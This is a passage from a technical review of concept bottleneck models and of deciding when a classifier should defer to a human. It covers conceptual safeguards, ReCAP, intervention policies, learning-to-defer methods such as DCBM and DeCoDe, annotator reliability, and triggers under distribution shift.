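The threshold limits the average error, so the error in a single case can be larger. When B is present and A is absent, the output would be only 0.60 if the system knew both concepts, but it acts on 0.915 without checking A. Such cases are rare if q_A is calibrated.

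The method fails when the detector is confidently wrong. Suppose both concepts are present but the detector gives each a q of 0.02. The average output is 0.066, so the system answers "no" without asking anyone, although the output for the true concepts is 0.95. Even if something else made the system abstain, the same wrong probabilities would rank the question about B too low, because its gain would be only 0.006, about a sixteenth of its value in the first example.

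### What the method assumes

The averages are only as accurate as the probabilities that go into them, so the detector and the task predictor both need to be calibrated using the methods described earlier. The method also assumes that people answer correctly.

Joren and colleagues assume that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the decision, which is rarely exactly true.

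They also assume that the concepts are independent of one another given the input. This can lead to unnecessary questions when concepts occur together. Suppose A and B in the example are always both present or both absent, and the detector gives each a q of 0.5. One answer about B would reveal both concepts and put the output at 0.05 or 0.95. But the formula still treats A as unknown and gives 0.175 or 0.775, so the system asks about A as well.

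The last assumption is independent training. *Measuring What Matters* tests whether a trained model can make proper use of a person's answers by "correcting" each model with its own concept estimates, rounded to present or absent. This adds no new information, so accuracy should stay the same. For a CBM whose concept labels came from an image-matching program, accuracy on the affected cases fell by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 points when corrected with the true values. Most of the harm therefore came from overwriting leaked information, not from the content of the answers. A CBM trained on the concepts that determined the label lost no accuracy.

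The same study shows that a change that improves a model's accuracy without human help can also make asking a human less useful. Its models sort pictures of robots into two types, and the detector did no better than chance at seeing whether a robot had knees. When the researchers stopped the task predictor from using knees, accuracy without corrections rose, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 before. A human answer was most needed for knees, and it could no longer affect the prediction. Builders who plan to ask people should not tune the task predictor to avoid concepts that the detector handles badly.

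### How much more the system can decide

Joren and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds and skin lesions, using recorded concept values in place of human answers. The table shows automation rates at τ = 0.1. The "plain CBM" uses the same detector and task predictor without averaging. For results that involve questions, the confirmation budget is 20%.

| Task | Network without concepts | Plain CBM | Averaging | Plain CBM, random questions | Averaging, targeted questions |
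|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

The most encouraging result was on melanoma, where the plain CBM never reached the threshold, averaging let it decide 14.3% of cases, and targeted questions raised this to 72.9%. On skin cancer, however, almost all of the improvement came from averaging rather than the questions.

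Averaging can also reduce automation. At a stricter τ of 0.05, it lowered the automation rate for flycatchers from 26.9% to 0%. Averaging makes outputs less extreme, so fewer may clear a strict threshold. This caution may be justified, but the builder should measure the effect of averaging separately from the effect of the questions.

The last two columns don't isolate the benefit of choosing questions well, because only one of the two models averages. Joren and colleagues compare random and targeted questions directly for flycatchers at a τ of 0.05, with averaging in both. Random questions automated 63.5% of cases, compared with 84.6% for targeted questions.

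These figures are noisy. In the same flycatcher test, the automation rate was 100% with a 10% budget but 84.6% with a 20% budget. An extra answer can occasionally make a settled case uncertain again, as learning that A is absent would in the example, but a drop this large mainly suggests small samples. All the flycatcher percentages are multiples of 1/52 and all the melanoma percentages are multiples of 1/70, which suggests test sets of about 52 and 70 images. If so, the 95% interval for the melanoma result of 72.9% is about 61% to 82%. The interval for averaging alone is about 8% to 24%, so the improvement on melanoma is too large to be due to the choice of test images.

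### When more questions save less work

Answering questions takes time, so a higher automation rate can still mean more work. *Measuring What Matters* therefore defines the work saved as the automation rate minus the average share of concepts that people check.

Its test uses images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once, and each of these 27 conditions is a concept. The system asks about one concept at a time, choosing the one with the highest q_k(1 − q_k) × |f₁ − f₀| divided by the cost of the question, and recalculates after each answer. The table shows the results for an ordinary CBM that had to be right in 99% of the cases it decided.

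| Images | Measure | No questions | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Automation rate | 79.8% | 81.8% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| Clear | Work saved | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| Hard to read | Automation rate | 58.8% | 64.7% | 70.6% | 88.5% |
| Hard to read | Work saved | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

On clear images, removing the three-question limit raised the automation rate but reduced the work saved. These averages are uncertain by several points, and the small gain from asking three questions on clear images was not statistically significant for this model.

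In three of the four designs tested on clear images, between 38% and 49% of the boards that went to a person stayed undecided even after the person had checked every concept. This happened because the task predictor had learned from examples what makes a board valid, and its predictions remained uncertain for boards that broke only a few of the 27 rules. Checking concepts can't remove that uncertainty. When the rules are known, as in Sudoku, the builder can write them into the task predictor instead of training it on examples.

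Even with an exact rule, small doubts about each concept add up. If each of the 27 concepts has a q of 0.98, the chance that all of them are present is only 0.98²⁷, or 58%. If the board is valid, a person would have to confirm 22 concepts before the probability passed 90%, so it would be simpler to hand over the whole board.

Small changes in detector accuracy have a large effect for the same reason. Making the images hard to read lowered the accuracy of concept estimates from 97.5% to 92.3% and raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%.

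The robot task was much easier to settle. One correct answer per uncertain robot raised the ordinary CBM's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 7.5 when questions were unlimited. The number of questions worth asking depends heavily on how the concepts combine. A builder can find this number by plotting work saved against the question limit.

### ReCAP

A conceptual safeguard uses every concept estimate, including the doubtful ones. In *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026), the concept detector can instead decline to estimate a concept. The system requests concepts from the detector one at a time, without human involvement, and uses as few as possible to make a diagnosis from a medical image.

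The detector can respond "present", "absent" or "abstain". It abstains when its estimates vary too much under Monte Carlo dropout, with a separate limit for each concept. To choose the next request, ReCAP uses one small network to predict the detector's response for each remaining concept and another to predict the diagnosis from the responses so far. It measures the remaining uncertainty, G, as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses. G is 0 when the diagnosis is certain and 0.5 when two diagnoses are equally likely. ReCAP requests the concept with the lowest score:

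score = sum over the three responses of (probability of the response)³ × G after the response

The cube comes from counting pairs of possible cases that have different diagnoses and that the responses so far have not distinguished. A pair stays unresolved only if both cases would produce the same response, which gives the square of that response's probability. Averaging over the responses multiplies by that probability once more.

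Because of the cube, ReCAP tends to request concepts that split the possibilities evenly and on which the detector is unlikely to abstain. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely. The detector always responds on concept C, "present" and "absent" are equally likely, and either response makes one diagnosis 80% likely, so G falls to 0.32. The score for C is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.32, or 0.08. A response on concept D would settle the diagnosis, but the detector abstains 60% of the time, which leaves G at 0.5. The score for D is 0.6³ × 0.5, or 0.108, so ReCAP requests C, which has the lower score. A rule that minimised the average G would request D, because its average is 0.30, compared with 0.32 for C.

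ReCAP can also identify concepts that are useful only in combination, which the safeguard's gain formula can miss. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and both have a q of 0.5. Learning either concept alone leaves the output at 0.5, so both gains are zero, even though learning both would settle the answer. In a simulation with such a pair among eight concepts, ReCAP was right 79.9% of the time after two requests, close to the 83.8% it reached with all eight. A standard rule based on information gain stayed between 70% and 81% for two to seven requests. However, ReCAP did worse than this rule after a single request, and also when the two concepts interacted weakly or not at all.

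#### Right diagnoses from wrong concepts

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues measured how often a correct diagnosis relied on at least one wrong concept. Across five medical datasets, the average was 27.1% for the best earlier method and 9.6% for ReCAP. ReCAP also used fewer concepts per diagnosis (2.0 on average, compared with 4.7) and was right slightly more often (85.8%, compared with 83.8%).

Part of the improvement comes from using fewer concepts, since a shorter list has fewer chances to include a mistake. After reaching a diagnosis, ReCAP removes any concept that the diagnosis doesn't need. On one set of 200 skin images, this step alone raised the share of cases with no wrong concept from 65% to 81%, though the removed concepts may still have influenced which other concepts ReCAP requested. The choice of concepts also matters. On a dataset of blood cells, ReCAP's lists were more reliable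 than those of three other methods even at the same length.

On BrEaST, a set of breast ultrasound images, the detector kept 59.58% of the concept estimates and abstained on the rest. Of all the estimates, 23.25% were wrong, compared with 9.60% of those it kept. Someone building a trigger that fires whenever the detector abstains can use these rates to calculate how often it would produce true and false positives and negatives.

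| | No request | Request to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate right | 53.9% | 22.9% |
| Estimate wrong | 5.7% | 17.5% |

This trigger would catch three quarters of the errors, but it would fire for 40% of the estimates, and more than half of those alarms would be false. The same calculation gives a catch rate of 44% on the skin images and between 58% and 75% on the other three datasets. These results measure whether a concept's uncertainty reveals errors in that concept, which the tests of CREDENCE did not. But they come from images of the same kind as the training data, and the BrEaST test set had only about 51 images.

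#### Why two uncertainty-aware methods did worse

The comparison also included two earlier methods by some of the same researchers that use uncertainty. EUAV-IP excludes uncertain concepts, and IUAV-IP is less likely to select them. On average, 64.0% of cases had no wrong concept with EUAV-IP and 57.8% with IUAV-IP, compared with 65.4% with Generative IP, which ignores uncertainty.

Both uncertainty-aware methods still clearly improved on V-IP, which is a fairer comparison than Generative IP because it also uses a trained network to pick the next concept, but ignores uncertainty. Only 50.0% of V-IP's cases had no wrong concept. Generative IP calculates a score for every remaining concept instead of using a trained network, which can make mistakes. The uncertainty-aware methods also used more concepts per case than Generative IP, 5.5 and 6.0 compared with 4.7.

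The gap between EUAV-IP and Generative IP also varies between datasets. EUAV-IP was 14 points better on retinal images, about 10 points worse on the breast and blood-cell images, and about equal on the other two. We can conclude that a good uncertainty score can't make up for a poor way of selecting concepts.

ReCAP could be adapted to ask a person about the concepts on which the detector abstains. Its selection rule currently avoids those concepts, so it would need to change to select them when they matter. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues did not test this.

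### Other ways to choose a concept

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) distinguishes static policies, which use the same order of concepts for every case, from dynamic ones, which select concepts separately for each case. A static order is easy to explain and staff, but it includes questions about concepts that the detector has already identified correctly. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes choosing the most uncertain concept as a common and effective dynamic policy.

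*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several policies that a builder could use.

| Policy | Concept it asks about first | Runs of the task predictor for k concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Uncertainty | The one with the highest entropy | 1 |
| Contribution | The one with the most influence on the current output | 3 |
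| Expected change | The one whose answer should change the output most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose answer should make the output most certain | 2k + 2 |

With 112 concepts, the last two policies need 226 runs of the task predictor, which still cost far less than paying an expert for a minute.

On bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 in order of uncertainty. On photographs of skin disease, expected change did best, but its lead over random order was smaller than the lead on birds. The ranking also depended on how the researchers trained the model. Expected certainty did worse than random order on birds after sequential or joint training. On artificial data, expected certainty was the best practical policy when classes came in groups of ten similar ones, but it did worse than random order when every class was distinct. Builders should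 therefore compare policies on their own data, with the model they intend to use.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine uncertainty, influence and cost in a policy called CooP:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Chauhan and colleagues choose the three weights on a small validation set. On bird photographs, uncertainty alone and influence alone each beat the best fixed order, and combining them worked better than using either one. The policy can also save specialists' time. For chest X-rays, they set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for findings that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to identify, and including these costs gave better results for the same total cost.

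CooP adds a concept's uncertainty and its influence on the decision, whereas the safeguard multiplies them. A sum can give a high score to a very uncertain concept that has no effect on the decision, so the product is the safer default. But with a sum, the builder can adjust the weights if one of the measures proves unreliable.

Influence can be unreliable when the training labels are poor. Park, Mun and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped some of the labels on a set of bird photographs before training. With 40% of the labels flipped, the task predictor gave large weights to irrelevant concepts, and correcting every concept brought accuracy to only 53.1%. A model trained on clean labels reached 74.3% without any corrections. The noise affected about 23% of the concepts more than average. These concepts often had high uncertainty, so Park and colleagues recommend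 asking about the most uncertain concepts.

Shin and colleagues found that setting a total number of questions for a whole batch, and asking most of them about the hard cases, reduced error more than asking the same number about every case. Asking about related concepts together was usually less effective than asking about the same number of unrelated ones. The exception may be a group in which only one value can be true, such as wing colour, because one answer then fills in the whole group.

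#### Questions that nobody can answer

The bird results probably exaggerate the benefit of asking a human about concepts. In the usual version of that dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept values, set by majority vote. If most black terns have dark underparts, the recorded value is "dark" even for a photograph of one with white underparts. A simulated correction therefore supplies a fact about the species, which can reveal the answer. A person would instead report what the photograph shows.

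*Measuring What Matters* reports a single training run on 25 species that used the original labels for each photograph. Correcting up to ten concepts raised accuracy from 39.6% to only 42.5%, while correcting all 312 raised it to 70.6%. With majority-vote labels, Shin and colleagues reached 100% by correcting every concept.

Policies that favour uncertain concepts are especially likely to run into this problem. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, CooP asks about the colour under a bird's tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which are closed. The dataset supplies both values, but a person looking at the photograph might not be able to tell what they are.

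People therefore need a way to answer "can't tell", and the system must not record that answer as "absent". Shin and colleagues tested this common practice of recording "absent" on photographs for which the detector had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting the concepts of hidden body parts to "absent" raised the error to more than seven times its original level. It is safer to keep the detector's estimate and ask about the next concept on the list, or to hand over the whole case if no other concept is worth asking about.

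## Training a model to defer to people who make mistakes

A trigger based on uncertainty assumes that the person will do better than the model. Sometimes they won't. In learning to defer, the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and it asks only if the improvement is worth the cost. The ideal rule is to ask when

person's chance of being right − cost of asking > model's chance of being right

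The penalty for each question is measured in mistakes, so a penalty of 0.10 means that the builder would accept ten questions to prevent one mistake. For a yes-or-no concept, the model's chance of being right is the larger of q_k and 1 − q_k.

Suppose the detector gives a bone spur a probability of 0.80, a radiologist is right about 85% of such X-rays, and the deferral rule subtracts a penalty of 0.10 for asking her. Her score is then 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the system keeps the case even though she is more accurate. The table compares this rule with one that hands over the case whenever the model's chance of being right is below 0.75.

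| X-ray | Model right | Person right | Person right, minus cost | Fixed trigger | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Keep | Keep |
| Blurred | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Ask | Keep |
| Sharp but unusual | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Ask | Ask |
| Easy for a radiologist | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Keep | Ask |

The fixed trigger wastes a question on the blurred X-ray, which the radiologist can hardly read either. It also misses the last X-ray, where the model is fairly confident but she is almost certain to be right.

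### How people get concepts wrong

To apply the rule, a builder needs to know how reliable people are. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) were among the first to question the assumption that people who correct concepts are always certain and correct. They asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 features, such as wing colour, the crowdworkers selected every value they thought plausible and gave each one a probability. This produced 4,984 answers.

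Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave 0% to many rare values, such as purple. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave unlikely values too little probability and likely values too much. Collins and colleagues suggest that participants saved effort by leaving out values that were merely possible and rounding probable ones up to 100%. The "correct" values were again species averages, so some answers counted as errors may have been right.

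These answers were then used to correct concept embedding models, which have a side channel. Some answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, and others did the reverse. This happened even with an idealised policy that approximates the best possible choice of concept.

The way a system records doubt also matters. In the original bird dataset, annotators could only mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to convert "probably" into a number, and the number they chose sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide which values the doubt applied to. Someone might be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-like or pointed. Spreading that doubt over every beak shape made corrections much less useful. A system should therefore let people say which values they consider plausible.

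Models trained only on labels with no uncertainty performed poorly when given uncertain answers. Adding some uncertainty to the training labels helped, but adding too much hurt performance.

A person's average accuracy can also be misleading. In the robot task from *Measuring What Matters*, a language model and a simulated expert each gave the right value for about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's brought 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, but the language model was no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too. A builder should therefore measure reliability separately for each concept.

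The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the labels used to train the model. Park and colleagues deliberately gave CBMs wrong corrections. Models trained on clean concept labels lost little accuracy after a few mistakes, but those trained on noisy labels lost much more.

### Learning the rule from examples

Learning to defer trains the model and the deferral rule together. Each training example needs both the true value and the person's own answer. The objective is to minimise the average of this loss:

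| System's choice | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the case | 1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0 |
| Ask the person | Cost of asking, plus 1 if the person is wrong |

Developers can't train a neural network on this loss directly. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, but most small changes leave the number of mistakes the same, so they don't show which direction is better. Pugnana and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even in simple settings, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in general. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that learning-to-defer algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if any solution that minimises it also minimises the original loss.

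A common surrogate, introduced by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a bone spur, the model has three outputs that add up to 1: "present", "absent" and "defer". The system chooses the largest. The loss is

−log(output for the true value) − R × log(output for "defer")

where R is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for recognising the true value, and the second rewards it for deferring when the person is right.

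Of the X-rays similar to the one in the first example, 80% show a spur, and the radiologist judges 85% correctly. The average loss is lowest when the outputs for "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the proportions 0.80, 0.20 and 0.85, or 0.43, 0.11 and 0.46 when scaled to add up to 1. "Defer" is the largest, so the system defers to the radiologist, which is the right choice if deferring carries no penalty.

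Pugnana and colleagues use a penalised version that includes the cost of asking, λ (lambda):

−log(output for the true value) − (1 − λ) × R × log(output for "defer") − λ × (1 − R) × (sum of the logs of the outputs for "present" and "absent")

The second term now gives less reward for deferring to a person who is right, and the third rewards the model for keeping cases that the person gets wrong. With λ at 0.10, the proportions become 0.815, 0.215 and 0.765. "Present" is now the largest, so the system keeps the case. Its lead over "defer" is 0.05, the same as the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 in the ideal rule. The same algebra holds for any other values.

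These outputs are not calibrated probabilities of the concept. A builder who also needs q_k, for example to average over concept values, can divide the output for "present" by the sum of the outputs for "present" and "absent". This recovers 0.80 without the penalty and gives about 0.79 with it.

### Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models

Pugnana and colleagues' Deferring Concept Bottleneck Model (DCBM) has a "defer" output for every concept and another for the final decision. When it defers on a concept, the task predictor receives the person's answer instead of the detector's estimate. The task predictor can then make the final decision or defer it to a person too.

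The training loss is the sum of the penalised losses for all the concepts and the final decision. Pugnana and colleagues proved that this sum is consistent if training can minimise each part separately, which requires two conditions.

1. Developers must train the detector and the task predictor independently, so that errors in the final decision don't affect how the detector learns the concepts.
2. The detectors for different concepts must not share trainable parameters. Image models usually do share them, so the researchers first train a shared network and freeze it, then train a small separate detector for each concept on its output.

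Consistency describes only the solution with the lowest possible loss, and doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of examples will find it.

The sum also counts every concept error equally, whether or not it affects the decision, so the system may ask about a concept that makes no difference. The safeguard's gain formula would avoid this. The penalty for asking is also the same for a concept as for the final decision, although Pugnana and colleagues expect people to find concepts easier to judge.

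#### Results with perfect concept answers

One test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with class labels from people. The dataset has no human answers about concepts, so the experimenters assumed people would always get the 16 concepts right. The preprint reports these accuracies when asking a person carries no penalty.

| Model | What the person can supply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
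| DCBM | Concepts and final decision | 0.984 |
| Network without concepts | Final decision | 0.947 |
| DCBM without concept deferral | Final decision | 0.919 |
| DCBM without decision deferral | Concepts | 0.907 |

The full DCBM made 81.6% of the final decisions itself. It needed both kinds of deferral because some classes, such as cats and deer, have the same concept values, and the task predictor can hand over the decision in those cases.

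The comparison with the network without concepts favors the DCBM. That network could receive only real people's class labels, which are sometimes wrong, while the DCBM could also receive perfect concept values. These values are the same for every image in a class, so they partly reveal the correct class. The 81.6% automation rate covers only final decisions, and people may have supplied some of the concepts behind them. When the cost rose to 0.5, the DCBM's accuracy fell to 0.829, below the 0.878 of the network without concepts.

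The penalty for deferring strongly affects how much work people do. In an artificial task with perfect human answers, the DCBM handed over every final decision when the penalty was well below 0.05. It made about 30% of the decisions itself at 0.05 and about 83% at 0.15. A builder should therefore try several penalties on held-out data before choosing one.

#### Results with noisy concept answers

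For bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues simulated imperfect concept answers using the certainty the original annotators had reported, but assumed that people always named the species correctly. Deferring concepts brought no clear gain over deferring only the final decision. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%.

This result has two possible explanations. People may rarely have been better than the detector, in which case the system was right not to rely on them. Or people may have been better on some concepts in some photographs, but the system failed to learn which ones. A builder could distinguish between these explanations by calculating how accurate the concepts would be if each value came from whichever was more accurate for it, the person or the detector.

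Deferral helped the model classify a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass. The model deferred on 5 of 112 concepts and identified the species correctly using the simulated person's answers, even though some of them were wrong. It chose the wrong species without those answers. However, one of the deferred concepts concerned the bird's back, which is hardly visible in the photograph, so a real person might have had to guess.

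### Letting the model and the person decide together

Letting only the model or only the person decide discards information the other could contribute. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adds a third option, in which a small network combines the model's prediction with the person's. Another network, the gate, uses the concept estimates to select whether the model, the person or both decide. The model bases its own prediction on the same concept estimates and a side channel. Whenever the person takes part, they provide a final label, not a concept value. Users can also correct the concept estimates, as in an ordinary CBM, but the gate doesn't indicate when they should.

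No training data record which option is best for each case, so He and colleagues use a simple rule to create labels for the gate:

- if the model is right, let it decide alone;
- if only the person is right, defer to the person;
- if both are wrong, combine their predictions.

They also describe a softer version that gives each option a probability. Both options that involve a person have the same cost.

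The experiments used three image datasets and simulated people whose labels were wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The table shows the underlying model's accuracy without human help.

| Dataset | Concepts right | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 96.86% | 80.9% |
| Skin lesions | 80.91% | 78.9% |
| Celebrity faces | 90.68% | 35.3% |

The faces had 256 possible labels but only six concepts, so even perfect concept values could not identify most of the labels. The third option helped most here. In He and colleagues' tests on the faces, DeCoDe was the only method whose accuracy kept improving as people saw a larger share of cases. The other methods levelled off or got worse. A version of DeCoDe without the third option also got worse when human labels were poor. On the birds with 10% human error, DeCoDe was slightly less accurate than one earlier method when people saw few cases.

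He and colleagues also compared a gate that uses concepts with one that uses the image itself. With people who were right 70% of the time on the birds, the image-based gate was slightly better when those people saw few cases, and the concept-based gate was better when they saw more. Using concepts makes the gate's choice easier to inspect, apparently without much loss of accuracy.

When there are many possible labels, a person who makes mistakes can still help the model, because a wrong label is unlikely to match one of the model's top guesses by chance. Suppose the model gives one species a 50% probability and another 40%, and a person who is right 70% of the time names the second. If the person's mistakes are spread evenly over 200 species and don't depend on the model's mistakes, the second species is more than 99% likely.

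The same calculation can improve corrections to a yes-or-no concept. A correction normally replaces q_k with 1 or 0, as if the person could not be wrong. Suppose q_k is 0.80 and the person is right 85% of the time, whether or not the concept is present. If they answer "present", the new probability is

(0.80 × 0.85) / (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.96

If they answer "absent", the concept still has a 0.41 probability of being present. A system that averages over concept values can take this into account, and may abstain or ask a second person instead of acting on a mistake. The calculation requires a calibrated q_k, and it overstates certainty if the detector and the person tend to make the same errors, as they might on a blurred X-ray.

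### What the learned rule needs

Training a DCBM requires a person's answer for every concept in every training example, as well as the true values. He and colleagues' training set has 4,796 bird photographs, so asking about 28 features in each would take about 134,000 answers, 27 times as many as Collins and colleagues collected. If the system will work with several people whose strengths differ, it needs enough answers from each of them.

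This probably explains why these studies simulate so much of the human input. None of Pugnana and colleagues' three main datasets contains real people's concept answers for the deferral rule to learn from. DeCoDe's simulated people make random errors at a fixed rate, so they are about as reliable on one image as on another. Those experiments show that the system can tolerate unreliable people, but they don't show that it can identify the cases a particular person handles well, which is the main reason to learn a deferral rule.

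A person's reliability can also change after the model is trained. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Early in the morning they correctly cleared 82.74% of the cases without cancer, but by late morning only 71.70%.

Mou and colleagues compared an ordinary learning-to-defer system with one that also uses the time and the person's recent record. They simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 images. The ordinary system was right 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the time, and the new one 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar with the annotators' actual answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. Each annotator had given only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could be due to chance.

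They also tested something closer to deferring on concepts, a system that could defer separately on each of 14 findings in chest X-rays, such as a fracture. The simulated radiologist became less accurate during each working day, and the researchers exaggerated this decline to make the methods easier to compare. They measured the chance that a random X-ray with a finding scored higher than a random one without it. The average was 0.792 for the ordinary system and 0.836 for the one that tracked the radiologist. They did not compute a diagnosis from the findings, so the effect of tracking on a final decision is unknown.

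Tracking a person's reliability requires the system to keep asking for their answers and someone to check those answers later. If the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally asking her anyway. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning while the available experts change.

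None of these experiments shows whether a rule learned for concepts still works when the input data change. Mou and colleagues changed the person but used the same kind of images. The ideal rule compares the model's chance of being right with the person's, and the system's estimates of both could be wrong on unfamiliar images because it learned them from familiar ones.

### When a fixed threshold is enough

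If a person is equally reliable in every case, the ideal rule is a fixed threshold. With a reliability of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.10 for asking, the system should ask whenever the model's chance of being right is below 0.75, that is, when q_k is between 0.25 and 0.75. A learned rule can improve on this only if the person's reliability varies between cases and the system can predict the variation from the input.

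Much of the variation in people's accuracy may be between concepts, and a builder can account for that without training a deferral rule. The builder can ask people about a sample of cases, measure how often they are right about each concept, and subtract the penalty for asking to get that concept's threshold. If people are right about a yes-or-no concept only 60% of the time and the penalty is 0.10, the threshold is 0.50. The system would never ask about that concept, because the model's chance of being right about it is never below 0.50.

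This takes far fewer answers than a DCBM, but too small a sample leaves the threshold uncertain. If a person gets 85 of 100 answers right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy is about 77% to 91%, so the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.81. The detector also has to be calibrated. Neither Pugnana and colleagues nor He and colleagues compare their learned rule with separate thresholds for each concept, so how much the extra training data helps is unknown.

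Thresholds are better when human answers are scarce or staff change often. If a new group of radiologists is less accurate, the builder can adjust a few thresholds without retraining the model. Learning to defer is better when an organisation has many recorded answers with confirmed outcomes, the same people will keep doing the work, and their accuracy clearly depends on the type of case. For example, a hospital might find that its radiologists are excellent at spotting bone spurs except on one kind of scan.

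A builder can start with thresholds and collect the data for a learned rule while the system is in use. The system should also send people a small random sample of the cases it would normally handle itself. Otherwise the records will contain only cases where the detector was uncertain, and the builder won't know how well people perform on the rest.

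## Testing the trigger on shifted data and keeping it valid

Every trigger described so far, whether its threshold is fixed, conformal or learned, relies on a link between uncertainty and error that builders measure on familiar data. Distribution shift can weaken that link without noticeably changing the number of requests for human help.

### Does uncertainty rise when concept estimates fail?

The most direct evidence that it does comes from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who found that concept uncertainty rose overall on noisy bird photographs. Their plot pools all of a CEM's concepts, so it doesn't show whether the wrong estimates were more uncertain than the right ones.

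Kim and colleagues' probabilistic CBM became more uncertain when the relevant part of an image was hidden. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival training method, shows randomly chosen test images in which the same model often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see. These are only examples, so they don't establish how often this failure happens.

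Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track the evidence available to it.

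The results look better when stated confidence is judged as a trigger for handing over to a human. The table shows the results when the system accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71.

| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if it accepted every answer | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Automation rate | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 9.4% | 9.3% |

With two thirds of the frames removed, the system got only a few more answers wrong and abstained more often. It accepted 15 wrong answers, compared with 18 when it had all the frames. Even the study's main example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70, falls just below this threshold.

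A second measure is more worrying. Ortiz also used a separate prompt to measure the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer letter. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability barely moved, from 0.871 to 0.861. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the average probability was 0.872. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to about 9 in both cases.

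These results are for final answers, not concepts. Together with the tests on medical and satellite images described at the start, they suggest that uncertainty often rises under shift, but by less than the errors do. For concepts, the evidence shows only a general rise in uncertainty under noise. A builder has to measure anything beyond that on their own system, and the result will depend on what has changed.

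### Four kinds of shift

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish low-level shifts, such as noise and blur, from concept-level shifts, such as a new background. A low-level shift doesn't change the true concepts and wouldn't change a good detector's estimates of them. A concept-level shift changes the mix of concepts but not the right answers. Two other kinds of shift matter for a trigger because no score based on concept uncertainty can be expected to reveal them.

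| Shift | Example | Would concept uncertainty reveal it? | Would correcting concepts help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A grainy X-ray | Often | Yes, if a person can still read the image |
| New background | A water bird photographed on land | Not reliably | Yes, if the background misled the detector |
| Changed link between concept and label | Bone spurs that come from injury instead of arthritis | No | No |
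| Changed meaning | A clinic that counts only large spurs | No | Yes, if the person uses the new definition |

A background can mislead a detector without making it uncertain, because the background is often sharp and familiar. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, a CBM had to tell water birds from land birds after the usual backgrounds had changed. Its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 32.0%. If the model had only lost information, its accuracy would have fallen towards the 50% expected from guessing, so it was probably relying on the background.

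When the relationship between concepts and labels changes, the concept estimates may all still be correct. A concept trigger should not fire in that case, and the builder has to retrain the task predictor.
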